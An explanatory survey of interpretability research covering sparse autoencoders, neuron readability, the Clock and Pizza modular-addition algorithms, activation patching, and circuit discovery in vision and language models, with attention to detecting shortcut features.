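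*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of an image classifier. It found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron had seemed to cover, and split some neurons that respond to several patterns into simpler features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extended the approach to vision transformers and used the features to reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

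A good ablation test needs a comparison. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a feature of an aircraft classifier by blurring the image patch where the feature is most active and, separately, by suppressing the feature inside the network. The control for the blurring test is to blur a random patch of the same image. If blurring a patch of runway changes the label more than blurring a random patch does, the runway matters to the classifier. If suppressing the feature then has no effect, the classifier probably gets its information about the runway through other parts of the network.

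*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a linear probe that identified actions from a video model's sparse autoencoder features. The probe was right 19.1% of the time. Removing the 50 features with the largest probe weights lowered its accuracy to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. This shows which features the probe relied on, but not which ones the video model itself used. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed 100 features instead of 50, because some features had counted against the right answer.

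It is less clear that SAE features are the network's own parts. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score well on common overall quality measures, so those measures need a random network as a baseline, much as heat maps do. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds can also learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether this matters for ablation in a vision encoder. It removes a feature found by one SAE, then removes the best match from another, and compares the changes in the encoder's output. Because the second SAE may have split "snow" into "snow on ground" and "snow on trees", it also tries combinations of features. If removing "snow" changes a label with one SAE but not with the other, the result depends on the choice of SAE as well as on the network.

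Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were proving disappointing by 2024 and 2025, as features that had looked crisp turned out to be vague and practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In medicine, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that shortcuts are well documented in classifiers' behaviour but not in their mechanisms. Its researchers knew of no earlier work that had found the circuit behind a shortcut in a medical vision transformer.

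### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron has one main function. Cat faces and car fronts share a V-shaped outline, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* explains. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

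The most relevant evidence for image classifiers comes from the network InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with improvements that later networks use, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

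A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It estimated that about 90% of these had one main function and 7% had two related functions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one function.

Other work on language models supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

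Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password cracker and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

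That standard is less useful for detecting shortcuts. A neuron that responded to both wolf muzzles and snow, and raised the "wolf" score each time, would meet the standard because it contributes a single concept. Anyone checking for a shortcut also has to know what activates the neuron.

Other evidence suggests that some neurons really do respond to several concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Many of the features they learned corresponded to single neurons. But for the word "red", one language model used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder got clean "red" features by combining two to four neurons. *MonoQPM* (2026) claims that polysemantic neurons reliably emerge in classifiers when there are more relevant concepts than neurons and each output draws on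 many neurons. This conflicts with Cammarata's account of what happens in small networks.

How readable a neuron looks also depends on the pictures or text used to study it, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues. This is a familiar problem with shortcuts. If every wolf in the test pictures stands in snow, a snow neuron and a wolf neuron respond to the same pictures, and a researcher could easily mistake the snow neuron for a wolf neuron.

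Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, because the neuron may have a different role in combination with others. The invented network at the start of this section has the same problem. Each of its units has one plain meaning, but a reader can't tell from the names "muzzle", "snow" and "trees" that snow has four times the weight of the muzzle, or that the trees have none.

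## Can one show that a network runs a particular algorithm?

A researcher can know what a network's units represent without knowing how the network combines them. In reverse engineering, the researcher tries to recover the whole computation. They propose an algorithm that would produce the network's behaviour, match its steps to particular weights and neurons, and then change those parts to see whether the output responds as the algorithm predicts. The connected parts that carry out the algorithm are called a circuit. The most complete example is a small network that learned to add.

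### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, much as hours start again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is given only as a label, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network learns a list of 128 values, called an embedding, for each label.

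The network turns out to place the numbers on circles and add their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step, which brings together information about the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons compute cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
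3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these scores for five different frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of 0 or any number of full turns, so the score peaks when c is the right answer.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.90, 0.43) and (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The table gives the scores of all seven candidates for two frequencies.

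| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, so using several helps.

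### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the first signs of this algorithm in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The transform of the embedding had only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56, and later parts of the network made substantial use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, also reproduced the weights from the neurons to the answers, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

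The activations also fit the algorithm. Each of the ten patterns depends on one combination of neurons, and the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in those combinations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variation.

The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss.

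| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Only the ten combinations of neurons kept | 0.00000012 |
| Only the five frequencies kept in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| The ten combinations removed | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73. The falls in loss in the middle of the table are large as percentages, but they matter much less than the last row because the network was already almost certain of every answer. The network needs the ten combinations and almost nothing else from that layer.

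The account is most exact at the network's two ends. In between, 79 neurons don't closely follow a single-frequency formula, and the formulas for the others are approximations, so the evidence that the network computes these trigonometric identities is stronger than the evidence about how each neuron contributes.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeats this kind of test on new networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. Keeping only the average activation and five Fourier components preserved the networks' solutions, and those components were also necessary.

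A researcher who looks for the wrong kind of pattern can miss an algorithm like this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a network that multiplies modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Such networks had seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method, but the paper found that this impression came from using a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained.

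### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They calculated one loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and another, on the training pairs, with those frequencies removed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the loss with only the key frequencies began to fall and the loss without them rose, as the circle algorithm replaced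 the memorised answers. Test loss dropped suddenly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost the rest of the memorised solution.

Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, seems to drive the change, because the circle algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes building the circle into the network's design, in the expectation that the network would then skip the long memorising phase.

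So a general rule was forming for thousands of passes without any change in test accuracy to reveal it. But the measures that revealed it depend on five frequencies that the researchers knew only from the finished network, and the researchers could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Similar networks can learn to add in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59: a standard one and one with constant attention, whose attention step could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard network then added angles, a method the researchers call the Clock, while the other used a method they call the Pizza.

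The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a single Pizza circle gives the same result for both pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. In the sum 3 + 6 modulo 7, the two numbers are nearly opposite when k = 1, and the first factor is only 0.22. When k = 2 it is 0.90, so a second circle makes up for the small factor in the first circle.

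Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the constant-attention network to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed for particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the standard network's stayed at 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only the Clock might have accepted it as a rough description.

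Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned something more complicated. Finding an algorithm in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network uses it, even one trained on the same data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a related result for language models, which can represent numbers with the same waves and still differ in functional structure.

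### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation shows that a part matters, but a proposed algorithm also implies what should happen if that part held a different value. Researchers test this by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the one the network computes for another input. If a Clock network is adding 3 + 6 modulo 7 and researchers replace its values for 3 with its values for 5, the output should change from 2 to 4. They often measure success as the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

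Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes many swaps at once. The researcher states which inputs should be interchangeable at each step if the proposed algorithm is right. A program then replaces each internal value with the value from a randomly chosen interchangeable input. It replaces values that are irrelevant to the proposed algorithm with values from any input. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

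For example, someone might propose that only the sum matters after the neuron layer. Then 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 should be interchangeable. They are in an ideal Clock network, where the right answer scores 1 on each circle for both pairs. In a Pizza network with k = 1, swapping 3 + 6 for 4 + 5 raises that score from 0.22 to 0.90, because 4 and 5 are neighbours on the circle and 3 and 6 are nearly opposite. The label stays the same, so the proposal would pass a test that compared only labels but fail one that compared scores.

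Causal scrubbing can also be too easy to pass. A proposal that everything matters and no two inputs are interchangeable allows no swaps, so it can't fail. To be useful, a proposal has to specify what doesn't matter.

### Curves and cars in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its early neurons detect curves. Each responds most strongly to curves facing one direction, and when the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's grew. *Curve Detectors* adds that these neurons respond to curves regardless of brightness, texture and colour, and that the network developed them without being explicitly trained to.

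The weights show how the network builds its curve detectors. A curve neuron receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When a simpler detector faces the same way as the neuron, its positive weights form a curve, and when it faces the opposite way, the weights along that curve are negative. The neuron in effect detects short pieces of curve that each point in the right direction for their place along a longer curve.

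Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this explanation by setting a network's weights by hand to detect curves. Its neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of sizes and directions. AttributionLab also uses hand-set weights, but to test heat maps. The match in *Curve Circuits* is evidence that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't rule out that the original neurons have other functions. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

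They also describe a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. If that is right, an upside-down car should activate it less. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers took this as an example of superposition. Another circuit recognises left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways so that later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

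These claims can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But each claim explains only a few neurons, not how the network chooses a label. A classifier could contain a sensible car neuron and still depend on the road when it outputs "car". To rule that out, a researcher would have to account for everything else that feeds into the car score.

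### Circuits in newer vision models

Tracing weights by hand is too slow for large networks, so recent work automates the search for circuits. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) finds a separate circuit for each concept instead of one for a whole class. It notes that such work is still limited for images compared with language.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for the connections that vision transformers use to recognise a class. They pair each photo with a copy from which an inpainter has removed the object. One connection at a time, their program replaces the connection's value with its value from the copy, and discards the connection if the class score hardly changes. In one network, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on photos of the target class.

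They used the same method to study a real weakness of CLIP, which often labels a photo by the words written on it. They compared photos with and without added text, found the connections that carried the text's influence, and suppressed its effect on them.

| Photos with large added text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP outputs the class named by the text | 39.1% | 2.8% |
| CLIP outputs the correct class | 34.7% | 50.0% |

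Accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the circuit carries the influence of the text.

The circuits for object classes, however, leave out background shortcuts by design. Both photos in a pair have the same background, so swapping values between them can't show its effect. If a network recognised wolves only by snow, removing the wolf would barely change the score, and the program could discard almost every connection. To find the snow circuit, one would need pairs made by removing the snow and keeping the wolf.

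Circuits for the same class also differ between runs on different sets of photos, with an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.6 to 0.8. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the stable parts. For image classifiers, they run a circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of a class's photos, each containing about 40% of them, and keep a component only if the method selects it more than 95% of the time. With these settings, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one photo won't change those choices.

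For a ResNet-101, the resulting circuits correctly labelled 95% of ImageNet photos of their own classes, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. On the harder photos of ImageNet-A, the circuits scored 94% and the whole network 7%. The test for each circuit uses only photos of its own class, which makes these scores less impressive. A circuit that output "digital watch" for every picture would score 100% on digital watches.

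In the digital watch circuit, the neurons that Anani and colleagues kept respond to watch faces and dials. The unstable neurons they dropped respond mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists, or to other spurious patterns. Dropping them gives a cleaner picture of how the network represents watches, but they are still part of the full network, so someone looking for shortcuts would want to examine them. A stable neuron isn't necessarily relevant, because a neuron that responds to snow could also be stable if every wolf in the collection stood in snow.

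### Arithmetic by partial rules

A network may also have no single tidy algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced internal values with those from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", to find the parts that affect the answer. In the Llama model, the resulting circuit accounted for 96% of performance by their measure. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for accurate answers.

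Most of these neurons follow simple partial rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond, for example, when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Together, such rules can single out an answer. Suppose another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers between 140 and 165. The only number whose score all three would raise is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68.

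A program that compared each neuron's activity with a list of possible heuristics found a match for 91% of the important neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The drop was only partial because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. However, people made the list by looking for patterns they could recognise, and a program with a different list might have sorted the neurons differently.

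The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. Their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on average for those problems, but the difference was too small to predict which problems the model would get wrong.

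Later papers found more order:

- According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), models have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and altering the units group changes only the units digit of the answer.
- *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a steadily rising line, and add them with the Clock algorithm.
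- *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that in three Llama models the heuristic neurons behave much the same whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division.
- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds Llama using base-10 addition even for concepts that repeat in a cycle.

These descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a partial rule, but it could also belong to a circuit for the units digit, and its activity repeats every ten numbers, like a wave. The disagreement is about whether such neurons together carry out one procedure or only provide separate hints about the answer.

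Predicting new mistakes could help show which algorithm a network runs. The Pizza algorithm passes this kind of test because it specifies which pairs of numbers will cause trouble. Predicting only how often a model fails is less informative, because a correct prediction is compatible with more than one algorithm. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for error rates based on the idea that attention becomes imprecise when an input has many similar parts. The formula matches the observed rates in several tasks, including ones where the prompt spells out the algorithm to follow.

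### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the "exactly one" rule, for which LIME gives weights of zero. A network can build this rule from simpler steps in several ways. It could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then output 1 if only the first is true. Alternatively, it could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then output 1 if either is true.

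The researchers found 85 circuits in that one network that each gave the right output on its own. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical steps, all consistent with their activations. Starting from the algorithm instead didn't give a single answer either. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network, with at least one for each algorithm, and all 159 passed the value-swapping test without an error.

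As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical rules at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for a network like the modular adder. A logical rule with two inputs has only four cases, so many circuits can compute it correctly. The adder has 12,769 cases with 113 scores each, and Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza by comparing the scores. Many of the 85 circuits also share neurons, so they aren't 85 unrelated explanations. The paper suggests stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for the parts an explanation leaves out. It also discusses accepting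 several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

The choice of explanation can determine whether a researcher finds a shortcut. Suppose a researcher studies the network that outputs "wolf" for either a muzzle or snow, and searches for circuits using photos of wolves in snow. The muzzle half and the snow half of the network each reproduce every label on their own, so a search that keeps the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one. If it returns the muzzle circuit, the network will seem to have learned the right rule, although it still mislabels huskies in snow.
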